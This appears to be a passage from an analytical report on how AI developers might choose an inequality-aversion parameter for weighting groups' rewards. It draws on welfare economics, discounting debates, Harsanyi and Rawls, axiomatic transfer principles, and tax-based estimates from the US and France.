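The cost of helping people also depends on the policy used. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2020), in *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies*, studied 133 past policy changes in the United States and divided what each was worth to its recipients by its net cost to the government. In an earlier version, Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2019) report ratios generally between 0.5 and 2 for policies aimed at adults, but large ratios for children's education and health. Where a government can use such a policy,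 the income tax is the wrong benchmark for the cost of helping poor children.

### When taxes can undo what an AI system does

Hendren doesn't discuss AI, but his reasoning would apply to a system that distributes small amounts of money. Suppose the rewards under policies A (1 and 9) and B (4 and 5) are in dollars, with the first group at the bottom of the American income distribution and the second at the top. Replacing B with A would take 3 dollars from the poor and give the rich 4. A tax change that took the same 3 dollars would give the rich about 5.30. Policy B combined with that tax change would leave the groups with 1 and about 10.30, which is better than policy A for the rich and no worse for the poor. Even a developer with an ε of 0, who would otherwise choose A for its higher total, should choose B if the government is willing to make the tax change.

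Now suppose the group with 1 under policy A is the rich one, so that the poor get 9 under A and 5 under B. Policy A is then better under Hendren's weights, because it gives the poor 4 dollars more and the rich only 3 dollars less. A power mean doesn't depend on who receives which reward, so it ranks the two policies the same way in both cases. Because Hendren's weights depend on people's incomes and the weights that ε produces depend on the rewards, no value of ε can replace the ratio of 1.77.

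Most rewards in AI training are not money. This alone doesn't rule out Hendren's method, since he measures a benefit by what people would pay for it and includes benefits like better schools or less traffic. A developer could in principle ask what each group would pay for a better-behaved model. The harder problem is that an income tax can compensate people only according to their income. Some of the groups in *APPA* are whole countries, and no single tax authority covers them all. Within one country, every income level may include both people who like the model's answers and people who dislike them.

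Hendren considers cases where people with the same income gain or lose different amounts. To be sure that a tax change could leave everyone better off, one has to count only the smallest gain at each income, and to be sure that a tax change could do better than the project, one has to count the largest. If every income level contains both winners and losers, the smallest gain is always negative and the largest always positive, so the weights can't be used to approve or reject the project. This is likely to be the usual result when a model's users disagree about opinions rather than money.

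A developer may have more direct ways than taxes to help the badly served group. If it could train a separate model for that group, the cost of doing so would limit how much reward other groups should give up in a shared model. This follows Hendren's reasoning, but the limit would come from the developer's own costs rather than a government's choices.

### Kelleher's five approaches

Arguments about discounting mix claims in a similar way. Kelleher distinguishes three descriptive and two prescriptive approaches by the question the discount rate is supposed to help answer.

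| Approach | Question | Source of the rate | Kelleher's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity-cost descriptivism | Would another investment deliver more? | Market returns | Rejects it |
| Goulder-Williams descriptivism | Could the winners compensate the losers? | Market returns | Rejects it |
| Revealed-ranking descriptivism | Which outcomes do people alive today prefer? | Market returns | Compatible with both prescriptive approaches |
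| Prescriptivism about value | Which outcomes contain the most good? | Moral argument | Compatible with the other prescriptive approach and revealed ranking |
| Prescriptivism about all ethical considerations | Which outcomes are best once justice and rights also count? | Moral argument | Compatible with prescriptivism about value and revealed ranking |

Nordhaus's opportunity-cost argument is that a climate project should return at least as much as another investment would. Kelleher, like Dasgupta, objects that the other investment's return leaves out the harm its emissions do. He quotes the philosopher John Broome, who pointed out that correcting for this harm requires already knowing how to weigh damage at different times, which the discount rate was supposed to settle. Kelleher proposes instead to count the consumption that the other investment would have produced as a cost of the climate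 project, then choose the discount rate separately.

Goulder-Williams descriptivism is named after the economists Lawrence Goulder and Roberton Williams, who suggested that Nordhaus was really looking for changes whose winners could compensate the losers. Kelleher finds some support for this in one of Nordhaus's thought experiments. In it, the present generation cuts emissions, borrows enough to cover its losses, and leaves the debt to later generations, who repay it from the extra output. Nordhaus claimed that his policy would pass this test "by construction" and that Stern's would not.

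Kelleher's criticisms of this approach are also relevant to Hendren's. A change whose winners could compensate the losers need not improve anything if the compensation isn't paid. Adding up what people would pay, the usual method, can also give the wrong answer about whether compensation is possible, and sometimes both a change and its reversal pass the test. Hendren answers part of this criticism by including the cost of compensation and limiting his formal results to small changes, but his argument also requires the transfers to take place.

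The remaining three approaches are compatible because they serve different purposes. One economist could calculate what people alive today prefer, which outcomes contain the most good, and which are best once rights are included, using a different discount rate for each. Kelleher suspects that many disputes over "the" discount rate are between people who are answering different questions without noticing. He reads Stern as concerned with value alone and Dasgupta as concerned with every ethical consideration.

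The same could happen with ε. A developer might report one value for what the public appears to accept and another for what a moral theory implies, and both could be right. But the developer can train the shared model on only one of them, and knowing that both could be right does little to help choose between them.

### From a description to a recommendation

Kelleher and Wagner argue that nobody can be entirely descriptivist. The Ramsey rule depends on a welfare function that adds up well-being across time, and economists justify this form with axioms that people's actual preferences often violate. An economist who uses the rule has therefore already relied on abstract reasoning about what makes one outcome better than another. They ask why the same reasoning should be forbidden in choosing δ and η. A developer who calibrates ε faces this question too, because the case for using a power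 mean also rests on axioms.

A descriptivist can answer that moral reasoning itself supports letting the public supply the parameters, much as it supports democracy. Kelleher and Wagner find this plausible at first sight, but they counter with Broome's reply that citizens of a democracy try to persuade each other as well as vote. An expert who argues for a value of η is taking part in that debate.

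Kelleher and Wagner also object to how economists use the result. They compare a recommendation to a doctor's prescription, which is more than just another consideration for the patient to weigh. If the parameters only describe how people behave, the ranking of policies they produce is a fact about those people's preferences. That fact can be highly relevant to a decision, but concluding that anyone ought to follow the ranking requires a further moral premise. Kelleher and Wagner think Nordhaus missed this step. He criticised Stern for neglecting other ethical perspectives, then called his own model's policy, which allowed 3.4°C of warming by 2200, "optimal" without exploring those perspectives himself.

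Kelleher suggests that descriptivists should reply by giving up the moral claim. They can say that they are working out what follows from the present generation's preferences and leaving others to decide what is right. This position is sound for someone writing a report, because ministers can weigh the report against other things. It is much less useful to an AI developer. Training adjusts a model to raise its score on the objective, and no minister weighs the estimate first, so a developer who puts an estimated ε into the objective has already treated it as a recommendation.

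For a developer, the better reply is to state openly the moral premise needed to get from fact to recommendation, which is that someone who holds power over many people without a mandate ought to use values those people have settled by a fair procedure. People who disagree about ε may still be able to agree on that premise. Kelleher and Wagner's view is compatible with it, since they accept that a policy the public chooses fairly and democratically plausibly ought to go ahead. Broome's point about persuasion doesn't refute it either, because others are free to reject an economist's published argument for a high η, whereas a developer who trains a model with a high ε has applied it to everyone who uses the model.

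However, the public has rarely chosen a value of ε. Researchers have inferred it from tax laws and health budgets, which elected governments passed for many reasons. The premise supports using a calibrated ε most strongly when the system faces nearly the same decision the public has already made, such as dividing a health budget among the same patients. The support is much weaker when ε comes from income taxes and the system has to decide whose opinions a chatbot should match.

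## The case for choosing by ethical argument

Even an accurate estimate of ε only describes how much weight people have given to the worse-off. A developer needs to know how much weight the worse-off should get, and existing policy may be a bad guide to that. Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek, in *Inequality Aversion for Climate Policy*, recount how the Trump administration changed the official American estimate of the damage from carbon emissions to exclude harm outside the United States. The Biden administration soon went back to counting harm worldwide. Anyone who inferred moral weights from this policy would have given foreigners no weight under one administration and some weight under the next.

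Researchers who infer ethical parameters from policy assume that the policy reflects what people believe is good. Del Campo and colleagues call this "a heroic assumption". They point out that all the policies we observe could be bad, in which case copying their weights would perpetuate them. They still collect such estimates, partly because a policy that emerged from a democratic process may express what a society wants.

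Greaves points out that the evidence can also be useful to someone who argues from ethics. A person who defends a value far outside the usual range may be committed to saying that the people in the studies have bad values, and should know this.

### When behaviour could reveal a moral view

In *Economics, ethics and climate change*, Dietz, Hepburn and Stern (2008) give four conditions that would have to hold for behaviour to reveal an appropriate ethical judgement. (Stern also led the Stern Review.) The conditions are easiest to see in the example of a tax system.

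- **Only one ethical view fits the behaviour.** Low benefits for the poor would fit a legislature that cares little about inequality, but also one that cares a lot and believes that benefits discourage work.
- **People know the facts and reason well.** Voters may support a tax system because they are badly wrong about how unequal incomes are.
- **The situation is similar enough.** Dietz and colleagues compare this to physics, where a result from a vacuum doesn't apply perfectly to a world with friction.
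- **The behaviour expresses a view about what society should do.** Many people favour their own family when they spend money but want their government to be impartial.

They think real behaviour will rarely meet all four. Market behaviour has the further problem that markets give more influence to people with more money. If a market could set ε, the rich would have the largest say in how much they should give up.

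Dietz and colleagues prefer to ask people directly, because a questionnaire can address the exact ethical issue and give respondents the relevant arguments before they answer. This helps with all four conditions, but the is–ought gap remains. A well-designed survey would have found support for slavery in many societies that practised it. Somebody eventually has to argue that one value of inequality aversion is better than another, and philosophers and economists have offered arguments for values from zero upwards.

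### Harsanyi's argument for zero

The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that social welfare is the plain sum of individuals' welfare, which means ε = 0. He imagined an impartial observer with an equal chance of being born as anyone in society. For this observer, choosing between societies is like choosing between gambles, and a rational gambler picks the one with the best average result.

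Harsanyi also proved a theorem that doesn't need the imaginary observer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, summarise its premises roughly as follows:

- Each person chooses between risky prospects in line with the standard axioms of rational choice. We can then assign utilities to outcomes so that the person always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility.
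- Society's preferences obey the same axioms and treat everyone alike.
- If each individual is indifferent between two prospects, society is indifferent too.

A small example shows why these premises rule out inequality aversion. Two people can either have a utility of 5 each or toss a coin that gives the winner 9 and the loser 1. Each expects 5 from the toss, so both are indifferent, and society must be indifferent too. Since society treats people alike, the two possible results are equally good, and the toss is exactly as good as either one. A society with 9 and 1 is therefore exactly as good as one with 5 and 5. The same reasoning works for other unequal pairs, so only the total matters.

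A person who cares about inequality can reject the last premise. When each of the two says they don't mind the toss, they are thinking only about their own prospects. Someone looking at both of them knows in advance that one will end up with 1.

Critics also question drawing moral conclusions from attitudes to risk. The utilities in the theorem come from choices between gambles and needn't measure well-being. Suppose people are indifferent between a certain well-being of 4 and an even chance of 1 or 9. Their utility then behaves like the square root of well-being, since the average of 1 and 3 is 2. Adding up these utilities gives policy A (1 and 9) a score of 4 and policy B (4 and 5) 4.24, so B wins, as it would with ε = 0.5 on well-being. Harsanyi's theorem therefore supports ε = 0 on well-being only if people are neutral about risks to their own well-being. Otherwise, under the theorem,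 their attitude to risk determines how much inequality society should accept. Dietz and colleagues accept that risk and inequality are related but call it "a substantial leap" to treat aversion to one as aversion to the other.

Aouad and colleagues use the theorem to justify training a language model to maximise its users' average utility. They acknowledge in a footnote that their utilities are for definite outcomes, whereas the theorem needs utilities for gambles. In their model, the size of a utility difference depends on how consistently a user picks one answer over another, not on how the user would gamble between them. A developer with rewards of this kind therefore can't cite Harsanyi as a reason for ε = 0 without further argument.

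### Priority for the worse-off

Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worse-off. As Greaves explains, they add up a transformed version of each person's well-being, which rises more and more slowly as the person's life gets better. A power mean with ε above 0 ranks outcomes in the same way.

Egalitarians favor helping the worse-off because they object to the gap between people. For them, the value of helping one person depends on how everyone else is doing, whereas for prioritarians it depends only on how that person is doing. The power mean matches the prioritarian view because the relative weight it gives two groups depends only on those groups' rewards. A developer who thinks gaps are bad in themselves would need another kind of rule.

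Prioritarianism excludes ε = 0 but little else. At ε = 0.01, a person with a tenth of someone else's well-being gets only about 2 percent more weight. Hardly anyone would call that priority, but the general idea of prioritarianism doesn't specify how large ε must be.

The Rawlsian rule, at the far end of the scale, leaves out most of what Rawls proposed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. He measured advantage in primary goods, such as income, wealth and opportunities, which people need whatever their aims. He applied the principle to a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and economic system, and ranked equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity above it.

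These details limit how far Rawls's argument applies to AI. The group that gets the lowest reward from a language model might be rich people who are hard to please. A rule with unlimited ε would put all its weight on them, although Rawls would not have counted them as the least advantaged. The tone of a chatbot's answers is also hardly a basic institution, though a system that decides who receives state benefits comes closer to being part of one. A developer may have good reasons to maximise the lowest reward, but they have to be about rewards, and Rawls's argument doesn't supply them.

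### What principles about transfers require

One can also start from a principle about transfers and calculate which values satisfy it. The best-known such principle, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, holds that a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement as long as it doesn't reverse their positions.

When applied to money, the Pigou–Dalton principle requires only that η be above 0. A utilitarian can accept this because a pound may be more useful to the poorer person. When applied to well-being, the principle requires that ε be above 0. A utilitarian has to reject this because moving a unit of well-being from one person to another leaves the total unchanged.

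Del Campo and colleagues found three axiomatic studies that limit the inequality aversion parameter. Their parameter applies to consumption, so it is η in this report. The last column of the table converts each result to ε using η = γ + ε(1 − γ), with individual curvature γ set at 0.5.

| Study | Principle | η | ε if γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigou and Dalton | A transfer from rich to poor that keeps their order is an improvement | above 0 | 0 is enough |
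| Fleurbaey and Michel | So is cutting the rich person's consumption by some percentage to raise the poor person's by the same percentage | above 2 | above 3 |
| Fleurbaey and Michel | A slightly weaker form of the same principle | at least 1 | at least 1 |
| Buchholz and Schumacher | If transfers become less wasteful, both sides should gain | above 1 | above 1 |
| Buchholz and Schumacher | Neither side envies the other (three versions) | 1, 2 or without limit | 1, 3 or without limit |

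Fleurbaey and Michel's principle is demanding because the same percentage of consumption is a larger amount for a rich person than for a poor one. Take two people who consume 3 and 1. Cutting the first by 50 percent and raising the second by 50 percent leaves both with 1.5, so the total falls from 4 to 3. At η = 2, the power mean of 3 and 1 is also 1.5, so the transfer leaves it unchanged. The transfer is an improvement only if η is above 2.

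Del Campo and colleagues reinterpret Buchholz and Schumacher's two-generation model as a rich country sending aid to a poor one, with some of the aid lost on the way. If the rich country has 100 units, the poor country has none, and half of any aid is lost, the best plan at η = 0.5 leaves the donor with about 67 and the recipient with 17. If the loss then falls to 20 percent, the best plan gives the recipient 36 but cuts the donor to 56, because aid has become a better use of the donor's money. This violates Buchholz and Schumacher's solidarity principle, under which an improvement in the aid system should not hurt anybody. At η = 2, the same change raises the donor from 41 to 47 and the recipient from 29 to 42. The effect on the donor switches from harm to benefit at η = 1, where the donor keeps 50 whatever share of the aid is lost.

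Buchholz and Schumacher's principles about envy give exact values of η, but the value depends on the version of the principle. The strictest version requires equal consumption, which no finite η can produce if some aid is lost. They thought the recipient should accept less than the donor because of the loss, and two milder versions give η = 1 and η = 2. If half the aid is lost, these leave the recipient with 50 and about 71 percent of the donor's consumption, respectively. Greaves takes this variety as a reason to doubt the motivation for the axioms. This is fair, since few people would have a firm view on which version of envy matters before seeing the value of η it produces.

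The formula for converting η to ε gives ε = 1 when η = 1, for any γ below 1. So a principle that requires η above 1 also requires ε above 1, and the developer doesn't need to know how quickly money loses its usefulness. The formula doesn't cover a γ of 1 or more. If money loses its usefulness that fast, a utilitarian could satisfy most of these principles with no inequality aversion. A developer can avoid this problem by applying a principle directly to rewards. The limits in the η column then apply to ε, but the developer has to believe, for example, that a 50 percent rise in one group's reward is worth a 50 percent fall in a better-off group's.

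None of the three studies sets an upper bound. Del Campo and colleagues conclude that the principles allow any positive value, though most of the principles point to 1 or more. Heitzig and Potham reached a similar lower limit for AI from quite different principles. So there is some agreement about the lower end of the range, at least among people who accept principles of this kind, but very little about the upper end.

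### Testing a value against cases

One can narrow the range further by working out what a value of ε would require in a particular case. Suppose two people have well-being levels of 5 and 1. At ε = 2, a small gain for the worse-off person counts 5² = 25 times as much as the same gain for the other. If a doctor can spare either the worse-off person one hour of pain or the better-off person 24 hours of the same pain, ε = 2 favours helping the worse-off person, assuming that each hour makes the same small difference to either person's well-being.

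Some readers will accept this and others will think it absurd. Those who reject it can ask how long the better-off person's pain would have to last before it took priority. At ε = 1, it takes priority once it lasts more than five hours, and at ε = 3 it would have to last more than 125. A reader who answers ten hours has an ε of about 1.4, because 5^1.4 is roughly 10.

The example uses pain because an example about money would mix ε with individual curvature. To test ε alone, an example has to hold the size of the benefit fixed.

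Questions about money are appropriate for η, so economists use leaky-bucket questions, which ask how much of a transfer from rich to poor can be lost before the transfer stops being worthwhile. Dietz and colleagues apply one to η = 1. If the richer person has eight times the poorer person's income, a small transfer is worthwhile under η = 1 even if almost 87.5 percent of it is lost. Anyone who finds that too wasteful should think η = 1 is too high. In Greaves's example, the incomes are 50,000 and 20,000 pounds, and a person who would accept a loss of at most 40 percent has an η of about 0.55.

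A case can also count against the whole family of rules. Dietz and colleagues quote Beckerman and Pasek's remark that a cost-benefit analysis in ancient Rome would probably have favored throwing Christians to the lions. Suppose such a spectacle lowers one victim from 5 to 1 and raises each spectator from 5 to 5.001. At ε = 0, the rule favors the spectacle once there are more than 4,000 spectators. The threshold rises to about 20,000 at ε = 2 and about 60,000 at ε = 3. At any finite ε, the rule favors the spectacle if the crowd is large enough. Someone who objects however large the crowd is probably objecting to the act itself, as a violation of the victim's rights, and no choice of ε can express that objection.

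Medical emergencies create a different difficulty. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, observe that hospitals often give priority to the sickest patients in normal times, while crisis guidelines favour those most likely to survive. New York's 2015 guidelines for allocating ventilators in an influenza pandemic made saving the most lives the main goal. Suppose one ventilator could raise either of two patients' survival chances by half, from 20 to 30 percent for one or from 50 to 75 percent for the other. If we treat these chances as the levels of benefit, maximising a power mean gives the ventilator to the stronger patient at any ε below 1 and to the weaker patient at any ε above 1. This holds for any starting chances, provided the ventilator multiplies both by the same factor. Normal practice therefore implies an ε above 1 and crisis practice an ε below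 1.

Echenique and colleagues respond with a rule that becomes more averse to inequality as society becomes better off. They also describe rules that do the opposite, for cases such as education, where governments have reacted to crises by moving money towards vulnerable students. Someone who wants to keep a single ε has to either say that one of the hospital practices is wrong or explain the switch another way.

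When a value of ε conflicts with a judgement about a case, a person may give up either one. Rawls used the term reflective equilibrium for the state people reach by adjusting their principles and judgements until the two agree. Two careful people can go through this process and still end up with different values of ε.

### Ethicists disagree

If experts can't agree on ε, a developer who consults them may just pick the expert whose answer they like. Dietz and colleagues concede that even the most distinguished philosophers disagree on important questions, and mention that Aristotle defended slavery. But Aristotle was defending an existing institution, and an economist who inferred moral weights from the laws of his time would also have given slaves very little weight. People who later condemned slavery had to reject existing practice as a standard.

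Measurement doesn't avoid disagreement either, since the 24 empirical studies that Del Campo and colleagues review produce widely different values. Disagreement about ε matters only if the values fall on opposite sides of a tipping point, where the preferred policy changes. Someone who favours ε = 1 and someone who favours ε = 5 would both choose policy B over policy A, and only a utilitarian, or a prioritarian very close to utilitarianism, would choose A.

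Some disagreements also shrink when people discuss a specific case. Dietz and colleagues draw on the philosopher David Wiggins, who was modestly optimistic that moral claims may find universal support once the circumstances are fully described. Two doctors who argue about whether to treat the sickest first may discover that one was thinking of an ordinary week and the other of a pandemic. Describing the case fully won't reconcile a convinced utilitarian with a convinced prioritarian, so a developer whose decision depends on that dispute will have to take a side and give reasons.

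### A chosen number may be paternalistic

Weitzman's charge of paternalism against Stern doesn't fit the choice of ε well. Paternalism ordinarily means overriding someone's choices for their own good, whereas ε determines how much one group should give up for another. Greaves makes a similar distinction about discounting. She argues that evidence of people caring less about their own future well-being is presumably irrelevant to whether a government should care less about future generations.

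She also asks whom a government should serve. If it is only the agent of present voters, it should follow their preferences. But Pigou described it as "the trustee for unborn generations as well as for its present citizens", and a trustee must sometimes resist what voters want. An AI system may also affect people who had no part in the decisions from which a researcher estimates ε. If the estimate comes from British income tax, users in Kenya and British children had no vote on that tax, so the estimated value is imposed on them as much as a chosen one would be.

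The more serious worry is the developer's power over users, but calibration reduces this power less than it appears to, because the developer still has to decide which country's policies to use, and which kind. Del Campo and colleagues find that estimates of η from income taxes are usually above 1 while those from foreign aid are usually below 1, so a developer could raise or lower the number just by choosing the source. If the developer argues for a value openly, other people can see the reasons and attack them. Dietz and colleagues open their paper by quoting the economist Amartya Sen, who wanted the values in social evaluations to be explicit "rather than being shielded from scrutiny". An estimate from tax data can shield them because it looks like a fact about the world. Still, giving good reasons for a value doesn't entitle anyone to impose it, and Dietz and colleagues note that even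 the best judge of an ethical question needn't be the right person to decide it.

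## What markets and tax systems reveal

To infer ε from behaviour, a researcher has to find choices that depend on it. People reveal a lot about what money is worth to them when they save or buy insurance, but these choices don't involve weighing one person's benefit against another's. Setting taxes does, but to infer ε from a tax law, a researcher has to assume what lawmakers were trying to achieve, and different assumptions can give very different values for the same law.

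### What saving and insurance measure

A person who saves gives up consumption now to have more later. If extra money quickly becomes less useful to them as they get richer, they will put off little consumption even at a high interest rate. Under the Ramsey rule, someone who plans well lets their consumption grow at the rate g that makes δ + ηg equal to the interest rate. Here η describes only how this person values their own money.

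Nordhaus couldn't separate δ from η because he had only one observation, but two are enough. Suppose a household lets its consumption grow by 1 percent a year when the interest rate is 3 percent, and by 2 percent a year when the rate is 5 percent. Raising the interest rate by two percentage points increased consumption growth by one point, so η is 2 and δ is 1 percent. This assumes that nothing else about the household changed.

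Researchers can estimate an elasticity from insurance purchases because people who dislike large losses will pay more than the average loss to avoid them. Take someone with 40,000 pounds who has a 10 percent chance of losing half of it. The average loss is 2,000 pounds. The most this person would pay for full cover is 2,000 pounds at an elasticity of 0, about 2,700 at 1, 3,600 at 2 and 4,900 at 3. A researcher who knows the policy's price and which people bought it can work out which elasticities fit their choices.

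Both methods compare the same person's situation at different times or under different luck. Suppose Ann and Ben have the same income and make identical choices about saving and insurance. Every pound might do them equal good, or it might do Ben ten times as much good as Ann. We can't tell which from their choices, because multiplying all of Ben's benefits by ten would not change his trade-offs. We can learn even less from those choices about whether a benefit to Ann should count for more if her life is going worse.

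At best, these choices measure individual curvature, γ. An insurance estimate may overstate γ, since people may buy insurance partly because they dislike risks to their well-being, in addition to the falling usefulness of money. An economist who uses an elasticity from markets to compare rich and poor people has assumed that ε is 0.

Even perfect markets would not reveal how much society values an increase in each person's well-being. Millner and Heal describe an economy in which people can trade every good, at every date and in every circumstance. Everyone in it values a pound next year against a pound now at the same rate, so prices are enough to compare dates. But most projects help some people and hurt others. To judge them by social welfare, a government must multiply each person's gain by how much an extra pound raises that person's well-being, and by how much society values that increase.

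### Whose preferences a price leaves out

Millner and Heal also doubt that a government can learn all it needs to know about trade-offs over time from prices in perfect markets. One reason, which they take from the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy, is that people care about their past as well as their future. Suppose someone has 100 pounds to spend over two years, earns no interest, and benefits in proportion to the logarithm of each year's spending. In the first year they give the second year half as much weight as the first, so they spend 67 pounds and keep 33. In the second year, when it is too late to change the split, they give the past half as much weight as the present and wish they had spent 33 pounds and kept 67.

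Market prices reflect only the person's view in the first year. If both years' views counted equally, the person would spend 50 pounds in each year. Caplin and Leahy found plausible conditions under which the market outcome is the most impatient of the efficient compromises between a person's earlier and later views. A government could therefore be more patient than the market without imposing its own preferences.

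People who aren't born yet can't trade either. Parents care about their children, so prices reflect some concern for later generations, but only as much as living people have. If parents give their children's well-being half the weight of their own, a government that respects only the parents' preferences will do the same. If it also gives the children's own preferences a direct weight of 0.2, their well-being counts for 0.7. Any positive direct weight makes the government more patient than the parents.

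Finally, prices reflect both what people want and what they believe. If the person with 40,000 pounds has an elasticity of 2 but wrongly thinks the chance of the loss is 5 percent instead of 10, they will pay only about 1,900 pounds for cover. A researcher who knows the true chance will see that this person won't pay even the average loss, and may conclude that they enjoy risk. Such errors occur in real markets. Millner and Heal cite evidence that different beliefs about coastal flooding can explain differences in how much house prices reflect flood risk.

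The arguments about memory and future generations concern patience, so they affect δ more than η. False beliefs distort estimates of η directly. A government can still use prices to see what it costs to move consumption from one year to another.

### Equal sacrifice

Taxes involve the right kind of comparison because they take different amounts from different people. One way to interpret them assumes lawmakers want every taxpayer to give up the same amount of benefit. A pound matters less to a rich person, so equal sacrifice requires the rich to pay more pounds. How many more depends on the elasticity, which measures how fast the value of an extra pound falls as income rises. If the elasticity is 1, everyone should pay the same percentage of their income. If it is 2, and someone with 20,000 pounds pays 10 percent, someone with 100,000 pounds should pay about 36 percent.

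A researcher can run this reasoning backwards, from tax rates to the elasticity:

- The benefit from income before tax, minus the benefit from income after tax, is the same for everyone.
- If a person earns one more pound, the two benefits must therefore rise by the same amount. The value of an extra pound at the income before tax must equal the value of an extra pound at the income after tax, multiplied by the share of the pound the person keeps, which is 1 − marginal rate.
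- The value of an extra pound is proportional to income^(−η), and income after tax is income before tax × (1 − average rate). So 1 − marginal rate = (1 − average rate)^η.

Taking logarithms gives

η = ln(1 − marginal rate) / ln(1 − average rate)

For a taxpayer who pays 40 percent on the last pound and 25 percent on average, η = ln 0.6 / ln 0.75, or about 1.78.

The formula needs only two tax rates, but the answer is sensitive to them. If the average rate were 30 percent, η would fall to 1.43, so it matters whether the researcher counts sales taxes, social insurance contributions and benefits. The method also restricts the possible answers, because a flat tax always gives 1 and any tax whose marginal rate is above its average rate gives more than 1. This may partly explain why the tax-based estimates that Del Campo and colleagues collected are usually above 1.

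The method makes the strong assumptions that everyone has the same benefit curve, that this curve has a constant elasticity, and that people don't earn less because of the tax. Its least plausible assumption is that lawmakers who impose equal sacrifice do so to reduce inequality. Equal sacrifice is a principle for sharing a burden fairly, and lawmakers can follow it without that aim. If taxes didn't change how much people earned, lawmakers with an η of 1.78 who wanted the greatest social benefit would take money from the richest people first, because those people would miss it least, instead of asking everyone for an equal sacrifice. They would take nothing from the poor until they had levelled the incomes above them.

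The elasticity in the formula also describes a person's own loss of benefit. Strictly, it is what lawmakers believe about γ. Interpreting it as a combination of γ and ε requires assuming that lawmakers gave extra weight to the losses of the worse-off and then equalized the weighted losses.

### The inverse-optimum method at the top

The inverse-optimum method produces weights that average 1 across the population. Unlike equal sacrifice, it assumes that lawmakers were maximising social welfare. Hendren could treat the weights as costs without this assumption, but using them to claim what society thinks is fair requires it.

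The calculation is simplest for the tax rate on the highest incomes. *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy* (Lockwood and Weinzierl, 2016) quotes a calculation by the economists Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez for an American top rate of 42.5 percent. Besides the tax rate, it uses the taxable-income elasticity and the Pareto tail parameter. The elasticity is the percentage by which people's reported income rises when the share they keep of an extra dollar rises by 1 percent. The Pareto tail parameter describes how income is spread among the rich. If it is 1.5, the average income of people above any high threshold is three times the threshold.

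Suppose the top tax rate applies to income above $400,000 and top earners make $1.2 million on average, so each has an average of $800,000 taxed at that rate. Lawmakers are considering raising the rate by one percentage point.

- If nobody reacted, the increase would raise 8,000 dollars from each top earner.
- The share they keep of an extra dollar falls from 57.5 cents to 56.5, or by about 1.74 percent. With an elasticity of 0.25, their reported income falls by about 0.43 percent, or 5,200 dollars.
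- The government loses 42.5 percent of that, about 2,200 dollars, so its net gain is about 5,800.

Each top earner is worse off by about 8,000 dollars. The fall in reported income adds almost nothing to this loss, because people were already close to indifferent about the last bit of income they gave up. If lawmakers think the present rate is right, they must see the loss of 8,000 dollars to a top earner as just as important as the 5,800 dollars of public money. The weight on top earners is then 5,800/8,000, or about 0.72. In general,

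weight = 1 − (Pareto parameter × elasticity × top rate / (1 − top rate))

With an elasticity of 0.9, reported income would fall so much that the tax increase would raise almost nothing, and the weight would be about zero. A rate of 42.5 percent is therefore equally consistent with lawmakers who value a rich person's dollar almost as highly as anyone else's and think taxes discourage little earning, and with lawmakers who give that dollar no value and think taxes discourage a great deal. As with Nordhaus's market return, there is one equation for two unknowns. To infer the weight from the tax rate, a researcher also needs the elasticity that lawmakers believed in, which may not be the true one.

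A weight of 0.72 at the top is very high. In 2007, the richest 1 percent of Americans had an average income of $1,364,000, and the median family had $52,700. Diamond and Saez point out that at η = 1, an extra dollar for the richest 1 percent would be worth only 3.9 percent as much as one for the median family. If the median family has a weight of about 1, a weight of 0.72 at the top implies an η of only about 0.1.

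The equal-sacrifice formula would give a far higher η for the same people, about 1.28 if they paid an average of 35 percent of their income in tax. The two estimates differ only because they rest on different assumptions about what lawmakers wanted.

### Negative weights in France

A tax rate can be so high that cutting it would raise revenue, leaving the rich better off and providing more money for everyone else. Such a rate implies a negative weight on top earners, so lawmakers who knowingly keep it must regard a gain to the rich as bad in itself.

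Bourguignon and Spadaro (2008), in *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences*, looked for negative weights in France. They used a computer model of the tax and benefit rules to calculate how much of an extra franc each household in a 1995 survey would keep. They ran the analysis with labour-supply elasticities of 0.1 and 0.5, because French studies had found values of 0.1 to 0.2 for men and around 0.5 for married women. They also ran it with and without health-insurance contributions. These take roughly the same percentage of everyone's pay, but the insurance is worth about the same to everyone, so the scheme redistributes a good deal of money.

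With the low elasticity, the weights were positive and fell as income rose, as economists usually assume. With the high elasticity and health insurance contributions included, they were negative for about the top 5 percent of single workers, which implies that the government wanted those workers to be poorer. The weights turned negative at an elasticity of about 0.35 with the contributions and about 0.75 without them. A researcher who assumed an elasticity of 0.5 would therefore find negative weights only if the contributions were included.

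The result also depends on how many people have very high earning power, which surveys measure badly. Bourguignon and Spadaro describe this with a Pareto parameter for earning power instead of income. With a value of 2.1, which an earlier study had found for the very top French incomes, the weights stay positive as long as the marginal rate is below 58.8 percent, just above the highest rate in their sample. The French statistical office's estimates from tax returns, 2.9 to 3.2, lower that limit to about 50 percent and make the weights negative.

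They offer three explanations: the French authorities thought taxes had little effect on work, they wanted to limit the incomes of the rich for its own sake, or they weren't maximising anything. They consider the last two the most likely and find this almost reassuring, because real tax systems may reflect political forces more than a well-defined goal. But if the authorities had no such goal, the weights don't measure anyone's aversion to inequality.

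### The American trilemma

Lockwood and Weinzierl applied the method to the United States for every year from 1979 to 2010. They used official income figures for eight groups, from the poorest fifth to the richest 1 percent, and the federal tax rates each group faced. With a taxable-income elasticity of 0.3, the richest 1 percent had a weight above 0.6 in 1990, 2000 and 2010. The weights were also almost the same for everyone up to the 80th percentile. If η were 1, as is commonly assumed, a dollar for someone with 60,000 dollars would count a third as much as a dollar for someone with 20,000.

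They present the result as a trilemma, because at most two of the following statements can be true:

- The method reveals values that society really holds.
- Society believes that the taxable-income elasticity is in the usual range, up to about 0.4.
- Society's values follow the usual pattern, in which an extra dollar for the very rich counts for almost nothing.

If the method and the usual elasticities are right, Americans care nearly as much about a millionaire's extra dollar as about anyone else's. Anyone who rejects that conclusion but keeps the method has to suppose that Americans believe the elasticity is at least 1. Lockwood and Weinzierl found no evidence that they do. Official estimates had stayed low since 1978, and academic literature reviews also favoured small values. The remaining option is that tax law doesn't reflect the public's values, in which case nobody should use it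 to calibrate ε.

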